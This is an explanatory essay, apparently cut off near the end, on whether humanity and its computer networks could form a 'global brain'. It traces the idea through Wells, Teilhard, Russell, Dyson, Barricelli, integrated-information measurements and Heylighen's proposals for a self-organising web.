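# The global brain: whether people and machines on a planetary network could form a mind

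## What is the global brain, and where did the idea come from?

The global brain is the network of all people, their computers and the links between them, seen as one system that processes information like a brain. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, calls it a metaphor for a network that solves problems, makes decisions and learns without any person, organisation or machine controlling it. His history of the idea begins long before the internet. Some early writers imagined a library, others imagined a living organism, and a few expected a new consciousness.

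The modern version of the idea rests on emergence, in which a whole has properties or behaviour that none of its parts has alone. For example, nobody runs the bread supply of a large city. Farmers, millers, hauliers and shopkeepers watch prices and one another, and most mornings there is bread on the shelves, though none of them could draw up the schedule that put it there. This is collective capability, in which a network solves a problem that no member could solve alone.

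Collective agency is the bigger claim that the network as a whole pursues goals that are not simply those of its members. When a bad harvest raises the price of grain and draws shipments from further away, the traders' wish to make money explains the whole response, even though the market can look as if it were defending a target. A case for agency would need evidence that the market keeps pursuing a goal that the traders' own aims do not explain, and that it finds new means when the old ones fail.

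Collective consciousness is the claim that the network has experiences, so that a shortage would hurt the market itself as well as the hungry people in it. Full shelves are no evidence that a market feels anything. Discussions of a global brain easily confuse these claims, but evidence of capability is not by itself evidence of agency, nor is evidence of agency by itself evidence of consciousness.

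The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer held that society is an organism because it grows and becomes more complex, and its parts come to depend on one another. But he thought the comparison did not extend to the mind. According to Heylighen, Spencer's reason was that an animal's consciousness sits in one small part of the body, whereas in a society it is spread through all the members.

### Wells's planned brain

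In November 1936 the novelist H. G. Wells told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that the world's knowledge was failing to reach the people who ran the world. His main example was the Versailles peace conference of 1919, where he said the negotiators had used only a tiny fraction of the political and economic wisdom that already existed. He also said that President Roosevelt had turned to America's universities for guidance during the Depression and found that they had none ready. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) collects this lecture and several later ones.

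Wells's remedy was a permanent world encyclopaedia. The public would see it as a row of twenty to forty constantly revised volumes in every library, school, newspaper office and ministry. Its editors would write little themselves and would mostly assemble extracts and quotations that the leading authorities in each subject had approved. Where experts disagreed, the editors would carefully set out the competing arguments. Textbooks and shorter reference works would be based on the main set. The part that now looks most modern was an index to all human knowledge, joined to microfilm copies of the documents, which Wells called "a complete planetary memory for all mankind". Duplicates in Peru, China, Iceland or Central Africa would protect it from war. Heylighen quotes a similar idea from the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet, who in 1935 imagined anyone reading any passage from an armchair, on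 an individual screen.

Wells was fairly specific about who would run the encyclopaedia. A society of promoters would first commission a bibliography of perhaps ten or twenty thousand key works. A general editorial board, boards for each department of knowledge, and a paid staff would follow, all of them permanent. Universities and research institutes would send in new findings, and working specialists would be corresponding associates with the right to criticise and propose amendments. The main text would be in English. An organisation that had gathered most of the original sources would be "in effect a world monopoly" and could charge accordingly.

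Wells thought the encyclopaedia would lead to peace by helping people agree. He believed that human brains are much alike and that most quarrels of opinion come from upbringing, vanity and differences in terminology. If everybody had the same careful digest of what is known, they would come to share an understanding of the world and then a common purpose. He expected nationalism to lose its influence without a fight, since the encyclopaedia would not challenge governments directly. He did not claim that it would solve any particular problem by itself, but he thought no solution would last without it. Wells did not account for a common kind of conflict, in which both sides agree on the facts but want the same thing, such as two governments that want the same province.

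Wells was planning an institution, a "consciously and deliberately organised brain for all mankind". He thought a living thing "should grow rather than be made", and wanted several beginnings and no fixed constitution at first. But he expected people who knew what they were building to guide that growth by trial and amendment. He anticipated the memory of today's network, but not that it would grow without an editor. Penguin Random House's page for a new edition of *World Brain* likens the scheme to a predigital Wikipedia. The comparison fits the contents but is misleading about the staff, since Wells wanted recognised authorities rather than volunteers. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to the world memory that Wells and Otlet wanted, but that a world memory is still far from an active, autonomous brain.

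In *H.G. Wells's Idea of a World Brain*, the information scholar W. Boyd Rayward (1999) argued that Wells's scheme belonged to a body of thought that included notions of social repression and control, and that its picture of knowledge may no longer be acceptable. He extended his criticism to later accounts of a global brain. These, he wrote, share a belief that evolution is producing a living super-organism that ordinary people must serve at the cost of their independence. He thought the result could become "an expression of totalitarian values and authoritarian control".

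Wells's writing gives support to both sides. He described his network as "a system of mental control about the globe", and he dismissed the fear of uniformity by comparing it to a wish for every clock in town to keep its own time. But he also rejected dictators, party rule and government by professors, warned against a "knowledge dictatorship", and wanted nothing that would override the autonomy of universities or individual researchers. His intentions were liberal, but his design has a weakness in that it relies on the editors' good sense. Specialists may propose changes, while the general public mostly receives information. Rayward's worry seems right about a planned institution with a monopoly on reference knowledge. His complaint about evolutionary destiny fits Wells less well than it fits Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest who was working on the same theme in the same decade.

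### Teilhard's noosphere

In his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, the Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin argued that a global brain was already forming naturally, without needing an editorial board to organise it. The noosphere is his name for the layer of thought and communication that spreads over the Earth, above the biosphere of living things.

Teilhard argued that before humans, evolution only spread outwards, as species split into further species and the branches never rejoined. Then one animal became able to reflect, which for him meant knowing that it knew. Reflective creatures can communicate and combine, so the human branches began to come back together. He expected people to press closer together every year, whether they liked it or not, because the Earth's surface is closed, the population was rising, and each person's reach through travel and information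 was extending towards the whole planet.

He combined this with what he called the law of consciousness and complexity, according to which matter organises itself into increasingly complicated arrangements and becomes more conscious as it does so. On this scale, human brains rank highest so far. A planet full of brains in communication would be more complicated still, and so, by the law, more conscious.

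Machines had a large part in this. Teilhard observed that every invention soon belongs to everybody and depends on every other invention, so the world's machines were turning into a "single gigantic network girdling the earth". He thought radio and television already joined people in a kind of shared consciousness, and that electronic computers, with their hundreds of thousands of signals a second, would speed up thought. He even welcomed the unemployment that machines were causing, because it freed people for research, which he expected to become humanity's main work.

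He was more careful about the present than his reputation suggests. He conceded that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared on Earth, and pointed out that a brain consists of nerve fibres that do not think, while the noosphere consists of people who do. In 1947 he claimed only that minds in groups achieve results no member could achieve alone, such as the ideas of the atom and of evolution. He expected collective consciousness to come at a final point of union, which might take several million years to arrive.

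Teilhard did not doubt that it would arrive. "Every cone has an apex," he wrote. But the geometry supports less than he concluded from it. A crowded sphere forces people into contact, and people in close contact have often fought. Teilhard, writing two years after a world war, knew this and answered that things which seem impossible become easy at a larger scale. He presented this as a general lesson of science but gave no evidence that it applies to hatred between nations.

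### Medawar's attack and a biologist's defence

Teilhard made the case at greater length in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which he wrote in the 1930s but which appeared only after his death in 1955. In a 1961 review with the same title, Peter Medawar called most of the book nonsense and said Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had taken such pains to deceive himself first.

Besides the abuse, Medawar, a British biologist, made an argument. He objected that Teilhard presented the book as a scientific treatise but used words such as energy, tension and force as metaphors, while keeping the authority they have in physics. Teilhard split energy into a "tangential" kind, which physicists measure, and a "radial" kind, which he tied to consciousness. The best definite meaning Medawar could find for radial energy was information content. A fertilised human egg carries richer genetic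 instructions than a bacterium does, so it makes sense to call the egg higher in that respect, but not to call it more conscious. Medawar also found no evidence for a main line of evolution leading towards brains. Teilhard had obtained one by leaving out plants and passing awkwardly over insects.

If Medawar is right, as he seems to be on this point, nobody can argue from the complexity of the world's networks to a mind in them without a theory of how complexity leads to consciousness. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a gentler complaint in a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023). He wrote that people with diametrically opposed views could read the book with equal enthusiasm, which suggested that it had avoided the decisive questions.

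The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson (2023) defends Teilhard in *Reintroducing Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to modern evolutionary science*. Wilson went through the 1947 essay point by point and concluded that most of it holds up well. Teilhard treated culture as a second system of inheritance decades before biologists built formal models of it. He also took seriously the idea of a superorganism, a group of organisms so interdependent that it behaves like one, and biologists now study ant and bee colonies as superorganisms. They also have a theory of how superorganisms form. In most social species, selfish individuals gain at the expense of their neighbours, but groups of cooperators outdo groups of cheats. When a group suppresses cheating among its members, selection between groups becomes the stronger force, and the group can become so cooperative that it counts as an organism itself.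 Wilson corrects Teilhard's view that this kind of merger is unique to humans, since cells with a nucleus began as cooperating communities of bacteria.

Wilson's defence supports the idea of a superorganism, but not the claim that consciousness rises with complexity, and it contradicts Teilhard's belief that the outcome is inevitable. Wilson insists that evolution does not by itself make things turn out well, and that cooperation needs protection at every scale, even within the body, where cancer develops when cells begin to cheat. His theory also raises a difficulty, because groups become organisms by competing with other groups, and humanity as a whole has no rival. Wilson answers that people must set the goals themselves and deliberately select the practices that serve them, which brings the idea partway back to Wells's.

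### The argument from ten billion parts

Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain" in his 1982 book of that name. The subtitle, "speculations on the evolutionary leap to planetary consciousness", makes clear that his claim was about consciousness. He offered a numerical argument for it and hoped that meditation would help people make the leap.

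In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (1995), the complexity researcher Gottfried Mayer-Kress and his co-author Barczys took up Russell's argument that a new level of organisation has appeared several times in evolution once roughly ten billion units were tightly but flexibly coupled. They reported that a simple cell such as the bacterium *E. coli* contains about ten billion atoms, and the cortex of the human brain about ten billion nerve cells. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, so the next level might be close. Russell had thought of computers as links between people, but Mayer-Kress and Barczys counted them as processors of information alongside people.

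They also tried to estimate how closely connected people were. If each person knows *k* others, and no two people's acquaintances overlap, then *n* introductions reach *k*ⁿ people. With a hundred acquaintances each, five introductions reach ten billion people; with ten acquaintances each, it takes ten introductions. A neuron in the cortex has thousands of connections and needs only two to four steps to reach any other. Real acquaintances do overlap, and the pair acknowledged that whole disciplines can be cut off from one another. They also did not think that finding a fact was enough. A brain seems to bind scattered signals into one perception through bursts of synchronised activity lasting about a tenth of a second, and they predicted similar bursts in the network as a global brain developed. A message from Illinois took 70 milliseconds to reach California and return, but 500 to reach Japan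 and return. They acknowledged, in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *Gottfried Mayer-Kress*, that the network did "not (yet?)" make decisions for the whole world as a brain does for a body.

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated in 2009 that a human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. Heylighen used the older round figure of 100 billion for the whole brain and concluded that the world's population was nowhere near a brain-like level. But Russell's argument concerns only the cortex, which has about twice as many neurons as there are people.

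The figure of ten billion depends on what one chooses to count. Counting only the cortex leaves out the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which holds about four fifths of all the neurons, yet people born without one still think and feel. The bacterium is also a doubtful case. It weighs about a trillionth of a gram, most of it water, so it contains nearer a hundred billion atoms than ten billion. The roundworm *C. elegans* has fewer than a thousand body cells, but it is a complete animal with muscles, a gut and a nervous system.

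A supporter could reply that coupling matters as well as number, as Mayer-Kress and Barczys wrote. The network would need enough connections for each node, connections of the right kind, and enough activity. Those conditions are sensible, but they mean that we can't predict when to expect a global brain from the size of the world's population alone. Heylighen judged the numerical argument "not more than a coarse analogy". It didn't explain how or why a new level of organisation would form, and both he and the historian George Dyson, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), looked for an explanation in evolution.

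## Could a mind evolve in computer networks, as George Dyson argued?

Dyson, who builds kayaks as well as writing history, grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where engineers had built one of the first electronic computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines* he argued that software evolves, and that a mind might arise from it without anyone designing one. The book proceeds mostly through stories about earlier thinkers. Pieced together from its published excerpts and from his talks, the argument runs roughly like this:

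1. Machines evolve. The novelist Samuel Butler proposed this in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863). He thought usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. Watches, for example, had developed out of bulky thirteenth-century clocks and might one day make clocks extinct. Machines still needed people to reproduce them, but he expected them to end up in charge.
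2. Many people can form one body, and mechanical steps can add up to reasoning. Dyson (2000), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a talk to students, credited both ideas to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described society as a collective organism in 1651 and reduced reasoning to addition and subtraction.
3. Numbers inside a computer can reproduce, vary and combine into larger units. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli demonstrated this in the 1950s.
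4. Code now spreads over networks. In the excerpts, *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life* (1997), Dyson described programs passing between machines on floppy disks in the 1970s and then over the internet, until a successful program could run in millions of places at once.
5. Evolution has already made intelligence out of unintelligent parts, so it could do so again with people and processors as the parts. We might not notice. Butler complained in 1887, in a passage quoted in the review *Darwin among the Machines* (2003), that people refuse to call anything intelligent unless they can understand it.

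Dyson stated the conclusion cautiously. Tal Cohen (1998), in his review *Darwin Among the Machines*, took Dyson to mean that a conscious mind was inevitable, but he quotes a passage in which Dyson asks "what mind, if any" will result and says it is too early to answer.

Butler and Hobbes give the argument less support than Dyson suggests. Butler's letter is partly a joke, and ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. Hobbes's artificial man is created by people's agreement and has a sovereign, whom Hobbes called its soul, so it is an odd precedent for a mind that nobody planned or controls. The argument therefore depends mostly on Barricelli's numbers and on whether real software behaves like them.

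### Barricelli's numbers

Barricelli doubted that mutation and selection could explain complex life by themselves. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he wrote that a number that copies itself and mutates will never become more than a number. If a single gene has two possible forms, evolution can only choose one of them, but *n* such genes working together have 2ⁿ combinations. For three hundred genes, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He concluded that life began when simple replicators combined, a theory known as symbiogenesis.

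He tested the theory in 1953 on the Princeton computer, which had five kilobytes of memory. His world was a ring of 512 squares, each either empty or holding a whole number, and he filled it at random by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. The computer then worked out each generation from the one before, using rules of this kind:

- A number *n* moves *n* squares to the right, or to the left if it is negative.
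- If a different number *m* occupied the square where it lands, a second copy of *n* appears *m* squares from where *n* started.
- If two different numbers land on the same square, the square stays empty, or a mutation rule puts a new number there.

Suppose there is a 5 on square 10 and a −3 on square 15. The 5 moves to square 15. Because the −3 was there, a second 5 appears on square 7, three squares to the left of where the first 5 started. The −3 moves to square 12, which was empty, so it isn't copied. The 5 would have moved but not been copied if the −3 hadn't been there.

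Stable groups of numbers soon formed. One of them, 5, −3, 1, −3, blank, −3, 1, blank, copied itself as a unit. Groups could also cross, as when 9, −11, 1, −7 crossed with 5, −11, 1, −3 to produce 5, −11, 1, −7. Most of the new varieties that spread came from crossings rather than mutations. Neighbouring groups sometimes repaired one another after Barricelli deleted some of their numbers. Some groups were parasites. One of these, 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, blank, died out when alone but multiplied beside the pair 1, −1, which it gradually destroyed.

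But the evolution kept stopping, because within a few hundred generations one primitive variety would take over the whole ring. Barricelli restarted it by applying different mutation rules in different regions and by exchanging stretches of numbers between separate worlds. In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, who have rebuilt his experiments, list among his main findings that a world with one uniform rule produces organisms but not open-ended evolution. In later experiments Barricelli made the groups play a board game called Tac-Tix and let the winners reproduce. In 1963, on a much larger computer in Manchester, the groups briefly reached the level of a human beginner and then improved no further. He attributed this to limits on program length and machine time.

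These experiments are good evidence that evolution doesn't depend on chemistry. They are weaker evidence that cooperation arises by itself, because Barricelli wrote a rule that let a number multiply only in the presence of a different number. He also warned that the numbers were not alive. The most intelligent behavior his organisms showed was playing Tac-Tix at a beginner's level, and they needed a great deal of help to reach it.

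### Does software evolve?

A population evolves by natural selection if its members inherit traits, differ in those traits, and leave more or fewer copies because of the differences. Software easily meets the first condition, since a copy of a program is normally identical to the original. One objection is that people supply the other two, because programmers write the variations, and users and companies decide which ones to keep.

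Dyson himself raised the objection that software doesn't reproduce unaided. He answered that software corresponds to DNA, and that critics were wrongly comparing it with a whole organism. DNA doesn't reproduce unaided either. A cell copies it, and DNA that helps the cell tends to last. Similarly, people copied VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, because it was useful. In an interview with Cultural Daily, *Information Is Cheap, Meaning Is Expensive*, Dyson said that code evolves by crossing and symbiosis rather than by random mutation, which fairly describes how programmers build new programs from pieces of old ones. In 2000 he named money as the force that rewards successful code. By his 2012 talk *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, he thought the main driver was advertising.

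This is a good answer, because dogs evolved even though breeders chose which ones would have puppies. Some code also spreads when computer owners don't want it to. When Dyson went back in 2005 to the Princeton basement where work on the computer had begun, he found an expensive server used only to keep self-replicating code out. Such code can also arise without a designer. Ashford and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in which self-copying programs appeared among random programs that only interacted with one another.

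The bigger problem is that selection acts on parts of the network rather than the whole. Programmers reuse subroutines, customers buy programs, and companies adopt protocols. This selection improves those parts, but that doesn't mean the network as a whole is becoming a mind. Similarly, selection among the microbes in a pond produces better-adapted microbes without turning the pond into an animal. For the internet itself to evolve in Darwin's sense, there would need to be many internets, some leaving more descendants than others, but there is only one. David Sloan Wilson's account of superorganisms ran into the same difficulty, because humanity as a whole has no rival.

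Dyson's best reply is an analogy with the brain. In an interview for Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, he pointed out that a baby has more neurons than an adult, and that a brain develops by discarding the connections that don't make sense. One brain can therefore improve by selection among its own parts, without having offspring. Perhaps the network could do the same as people abandon useless links and code. But an infant's brain prunes itself under rules that evolved over millions of generations through selection among whole animals. People and companies drop code because it is unprofitable or inconvenient, and nobody has shown that these choices, taken together, would build a mind.

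### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Salon's reviewer liked the book but complained that it was never clear how routers, fast telephone lines and torrents of data would add up to a new intelligent species. Dyson replied in the same article that the machines are only part of it, and that the Net "wouldn't function for a minute" without the people sitting at their desks. This explains where the intelligence comes from, but a network that includes billions of intelligent people will obviously do intelligent things. That is collective capability, whereas the reviewer was asking about a new intelligence in addition to theirs.

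The usual word for how such a mind would appear is "emergence", which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked in his essay *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argued that being told intelligence emerges from neurons doesn't help you predict anything new, and that you could replace "emergent" with "magical" without losing information. He accepted saying that one thing arises from another if a specific mechanism follows.

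In 2012, Dyson cited the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, as an example of machines dealing with machines too fast for people to notice. Calling the crash emergent is accurate but explains very little. American regulators had already published a fuller account in 2010. An investment fund's automated program set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts without regard to price, fast-trading firms passed many of them back and forth, and other buyers withdrew. That account suggested remedies, such as automatic pauses in trading. The regulators explained the crash without attributing a goal to the market, so it is poor evidence of collective agency.

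Dyson had partly conceded the point before Yudkowsky made it. In a passage the 2003 review quotes, he wrote that explanations of emergence are "inherently illusory", and that emergent behaviour is whatever is left after everything else has been explained. His defence drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a complex system is its own simplest description. If so, a mind may have no short explanation, and it is unreasonable to demand one.

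That may be right about a complete description, but partial explanations are still possible. Nobody can describe a brain in full, yet doctors know which drugs will put it to sleep and what damage to its visual areas will do. Dyson does offer a partial mechanism, in which replicators combine and then undergo selection. It could explain why software becomes more complicated, but he doesn't predict anything about a mind, such as what the network would start doing once it had one.

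### Nobody at the controls

Since the book, Dyson has become less interested in self-copying code and more worried about control. In his 2019 essay *Childhood's End*, he wrote that programmers no longer run the world's largest computer systems in any meaningful sense: "No one is at the controls." He thinks big networks of digital machines now work as analog computers. By this he means they process continuous quantities, such as how often signals arrive, and their behaviour depends more on how their parts connect than on any program.

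Dyson's clearest example is a traffic map, from *The Third Law* (2019). Drivers get the map free in return for reporting their speed and position. They use it to avoid jams, which changes the traffic and therefore the map. Soon the system is directing the city's cars without any model of the traffic apart from the traffic itself.

This is a real form of control, and a company that starts such a service may well not foresee its effects. But the drivers want to get home and the company wants their data, and those aims explain what happens. The company can also change the routing or switch the map off, so the map does not yet qualify as collective agency.

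Other scientists pressed Dyson on the analog part of his argument at a meeting recorded in *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (2019). The computer designer Danny Hillis said that continuous and discrete signals are two engineering solutions to noise, and that either can represent things to any precision. He wondered whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction, and Dyson agreed that he was. Dyson's remaining point was that nervous systems work without a programmer, which is true whatever kind of signal they use.

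At the same meeting he said that the real test of an intelligent machine is whether it is intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence. He added that he already believed in such a machine and did not want proof. This is hard to argue with, because silence would count as evidence for a hidden mind, yet we would also expect silence if there were none. Butler's warning that we might overlook an unfamiliar intelligence is sensible and gives us a reason to look for better signs, but we would still have to find them.

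Dyson's predictions have a mixed record. In his 2000 talk, he doubted that he would live to see a machine on a desk that understood jokes. Chatbots now explain jokes, but companies built them deliberately by training neural networks on text that people had put online. No mind evolved on the internet on its own. But Dyson also wrote in *The Third Law* that people can build an intelligent system without understanding how it works, which is a good description of what those companies did.

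### Measuring how much a network acts as one

Instead of waiting for a network to announce itself, one could measure how far its parts depend on one another. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, tried this with phi, a quantity that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues devised as a measure of consciousness in brains. Roughly, phi is the information in a whole system beyond what its parts carry separately. The formula is:

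φ = Σₖ H(Mₖ,₀ | Mₖ,₁) − H(X₀ | X₁)

Here X is the whole system and each Mₖ is one of its parts. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for an earlier and a later moment. H(A | B) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about A when you know B. So the formula adds up what you can't work out about each part's past from that part alone, then subtracts what you can't work out even from the whole system.

If two machines each hold one random bit and swap them, machine A's new bit tells you what B used to hold but nothing about A's own past. One bit of uncertainty therefore remains for each machine, while looking at both together leaves none. Phi is the sum of the separate uncertainties minus the joint one, so here it is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. If each machine keeps its own bit, its present reveals its past, and phi is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. If both replace their bits with new random ones, the past is lost whether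 you look at the machines separately or together, and phi is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A high phi therefore means that the parts affect one another, but not necessarily that they are doing anything clever, since the machines that score 2 bits only swap what they hold.

Engel and Malone first computed phi for 68 groups of four people who did tasks ranging from brainstorming uses for a brick to solving puzzles from an intelligence test. They recorded only who was speaking or typing at each moment. Groups with higher phi did better overall. The correlation was 0.37, so phi accounted for about 14 per cent of the differences between groups, or about 8 per cent without one borderline case. They then examined the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles and found that the better articles generally had editors with higher phi.

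Their third study comes closest to the global brain. They used recordings from one internet backbone link in San Jose over six years, starting in 2008, and took one minute of traffic roughly every six months. Between 200,000 and 1.6 million machines sent data in those minutes, far too many for the calculation, so they drew samples of 100 machines. For every 100-millisecond step, they noted whether each machine sent anything. Phi rose over the six years, and since the sample size stayed the same, growth in the number of machines can't be the direct cause.

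The study is ingenious, but its trend rests on about a dozen minutes of traffic through one cable. New recording equipment made phi drop partway through, so Engel and Malone adjusted the later figures upwards. The trend appeared when they chose machines by following the connections between them, but wasn't significant when they chose machines at random. They expected this, since 100 random machines out of hundreds of thousands will rarely exchange much traffic, but it means the result describes connected neighbourhoods and not the internet as a whole. In two thirds of cases the first calculation gave an impossible value or none at all, and they had to drop the least variable machines and recalculate.

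The study also can't show whether the internet's rising phi corresponds to better performance. Phi could be compared with test scores for the small groups and quality ratings for the articles, but the internet has no agreed measure of performance. A record of who sent data and when also contains no information about goals or experiences.

There seems to be no later series of phi measurements for internet traffic. In *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* (2020), Takayuki Niizato and colleagues reported a jump in phi among schools of four or more fish. Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett compared several versions of phi in *Measuring Integrated Information* (2019) and found that no two agreed consistently, even on small simulated networks. Engel and Malone chose two approximations, so another version might have given a different trend.

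### Could a network feel anything?

Herbert Spencer was sure that only the members of a society feel, because the society itself has no single organ of feeling. He concluded that society exists for the benefit of its members, not the reverse.

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialism, the view that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised, probably implies that the United States is conscious. Most materialists would accept that a rabbit is conscious, and that an intelligent alien built very differently from us would be too. Schwitzgebel imagines squid-like aliens whose thinking is spread across many detachable limbs joined by light signals, and others whose heads contain millions of ants instead of neurons. If such creatures talked and planned as we do, it would seem prejudiced to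 deny that they were conscious because their parts were scattered or were themselves animals. The same reasoning could also apply to the United States, whose people exchange enormous amounts of information and which, as a country, defends its borders, takes a census of itself and argues with other countries.

The squid are a good answer to Spencer, since they have no single organ of feeling either. The comparison between the aliens and the country is the weak point. We would credit the aliens with minds because each behaves like one individual, with its own memories and plans. But much of what the United States does can be explained by what presidents, voters and officials want. Schwitzgebel thinks materialists must either accept that the country is conscious or say what it lacks, and that they have trouble saying what it lacks. He doesn't insist that it is conscious.

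Integrated information theory, the theory behind phi, suggests that people are conscious but the networks they form are not. Under its exclusion rule, where one system contains another, only the level with the highest phi can be conscious. Information moves far more densely within a brain than between people, so a person's brain should have a higher phi than any network the person belongs to. This is a judgement about likely values, as nobody can calculate phi for a whole brain, let alone for the internet.

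Under this rule, if a network's phi ever rose above that of the brains inside it, the network would become conscious and the people would lose consciousness, though they would behave exactly as before. Schwitzgebel has pointed out that an election with enough questions on the ballot might, in principle, make a country's voters lose consciousness in this way. Others doubt the theory altogether. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more phi than a brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

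A network made only of machines contains no human brains that could exclude it. But Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue that ordinary digital computers have very little phi because of how their circuits are wired, whatever software they run. If they are right, even a network that did everything Dyson imagined could have no experiences.

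## How does Francis Heylighen think the internet becomes a brain?

Heylighen, a professor at the Free University of Brussels, has worked since the 1990s on how a global brain might form. In a 1996 online forum hosted by Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts and technology festival, he agreed with a sceptic that the web was a superbrain "only in metaphor", but thought it could become a real one with some adjustments. He had to explain why billions of people who often compete would act as parts of one system, and how linked documents could start to learn.

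### Society as a superorganism

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) took his definition of life from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that keeps making its own components, as a cell does when it rebuilds its molecules. The definition doesn't require reproduction, and Heylighen points out that a childless aunt is still alive. By this definition society is alive, since people and their tools keep producing more people and more tools. A single country doesn't fully qualify because it imports goods, people and knowledge, so he applies the term only to global society.

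Heylighen thinks society is more like a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive alone, than like an ant colony. He cares more about whether it is useful to model society as an organism than about whether it really is one. In his model, the superorganism's goals come from public demand, which the market turns into prices. This is at most a weak form of collective agency, because the goals are still the combined wishes of the members.

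Heylighen's account of how such a system arises comes from Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist and Soviet dissident. Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for separate systems coming under a new, higher level of control, as cells did in the first animals. Heylighen thinks humanity is going through another such transition, driven by the division of labour. People who specialise get better at one job and come to depend on others for everything else, so the parts of society become both more different and more closely connected.

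### The free-rider problem

These transitions are rare because cooperation attracts free riders, who profit from it without contributing. Suppose a fishing village agrees to limit its catch so that the fish can recover. A crew that ignores the limit catches more than its neighbours and still benefits from their restraint. If other crews copy it, the agreement collapses. Ants largely avoid this problem because the workers in a nest are close relatives and mostly don't breed, whereas people compete with the same people they cooperate with.

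In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), Heylighen and Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how cultures evolve, looked for controls that could keep free riders in check. Their answer, as Heylighen later summarised it, has two steps. First, people who live and talk together tend to adopt the majority's rules, and a free rider is usually alone, so the pressure to conform is strong. Second, groups with different rules compete, and those whose rules best promote cooperation win. In the example, villages that limit their catch would prosper, while villages that take everything would run out of fish and either shrink or copy their neighbours.

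The first step, conformity, could work for a village or a planet, but it preserves bad rules as well as good ones. Only the second step, competition between groups, removes the bad ones, and humanity as a whole has no rival to compete with. Wilson's theory of superorganisms has the same problem. Heylighen expected cooperation to spread to larger groups as communication did, but that may only bring more people under one set of rules without making the rules good.

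Competition between groups may even make matters worse. In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions* (2024), Timothy Waring, Zachary Wood and Eörs Szathmáry argue that people learned to exploit their environments by cooperating within groups, and that this habit now hinders solutions to global environmental problems. They expect competition between groups to escalate unless people deliberately change how cultures evolve. According to *Evolutionary crossroads*, Waring sees some hope in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and in the moratorium on whaling. But governments negotiated both agreements to prevent a harm they could foresee, which is closer to Wells's planning than to evolution.

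Heylighen also proposes a mechanism that doesn't need a rival planet. In a network of specialists, customers drop suppliers that do badly, so the parts gradually become better suited to one another. This explains a good deal of globalisation. But customers mostly want good products at low prices, so they may keep buying from a factory that poisons a river. Heylighen accepts that markets don't account for pollution and says governments must correct them. However, no government controls the whole atmosphere, so the free-rider problem recurs between governments.

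### A web that learns

Turchin also described the evolution of nervous systems as a series of metasystem transitions. At first, each sensor triggers one response. Fixed connections between pathways come later, followed by connections that change with experience, and eventually by thinking, in which an animal combines ideas it has never encountered together. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, thought the web was about to move from fixed connections to learning. At the time, a link stayed where an author had put it, and no author could know more than a tiny part of the web.

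Johan Bollen was Heylighen's doctoral student. The pair proposed that links should grow stronger with use, much as connections between neurons do when the neurons are active close together in time. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, gave three rules:

- **Frequency:** when someone goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
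- **Transitivity:** if the person then goes on to page C, the link from A to C gains 0.5, even if page A doesn't yet display that link.
- **Symmetry:** each step from A to B also adds 0.3 to the link from B back to A.

Suppose every link starts at zero, and a page displays a new link once its strength reaches 5. Ten people go from A through B to C. The link from A to C now has a strength of 5, so it appears on page A. If the next six people use it, it becomes stronger than the link from A to B:

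| Link | After ten people go from A through B to C | After six more go straight from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 10 |
| B to C | 10 | 10 |
| A to C | 5 | 11 |
| B to A | 3 | 3 |
| C to B | 3 | 3 |
| C to A | 0 | 1.8 |

Nobody designed the shortcut, and if people had ignored it, more heavily used links would have displaced it. The transitivity and symmetry rules add candidate links, and the frequency rule selects among them according to how often people use them.

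Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of the 150 most frequent English nouns, which began with weak random links. Volunteers saw one word and a list of ten others, and clicked the one they associated with it most strongly. They then saw a new list for the word they had chosen. The researchers ran the experiment twice in 1995, each time with over 600 volunteers who made about ten choices per person. The first run used only frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry.

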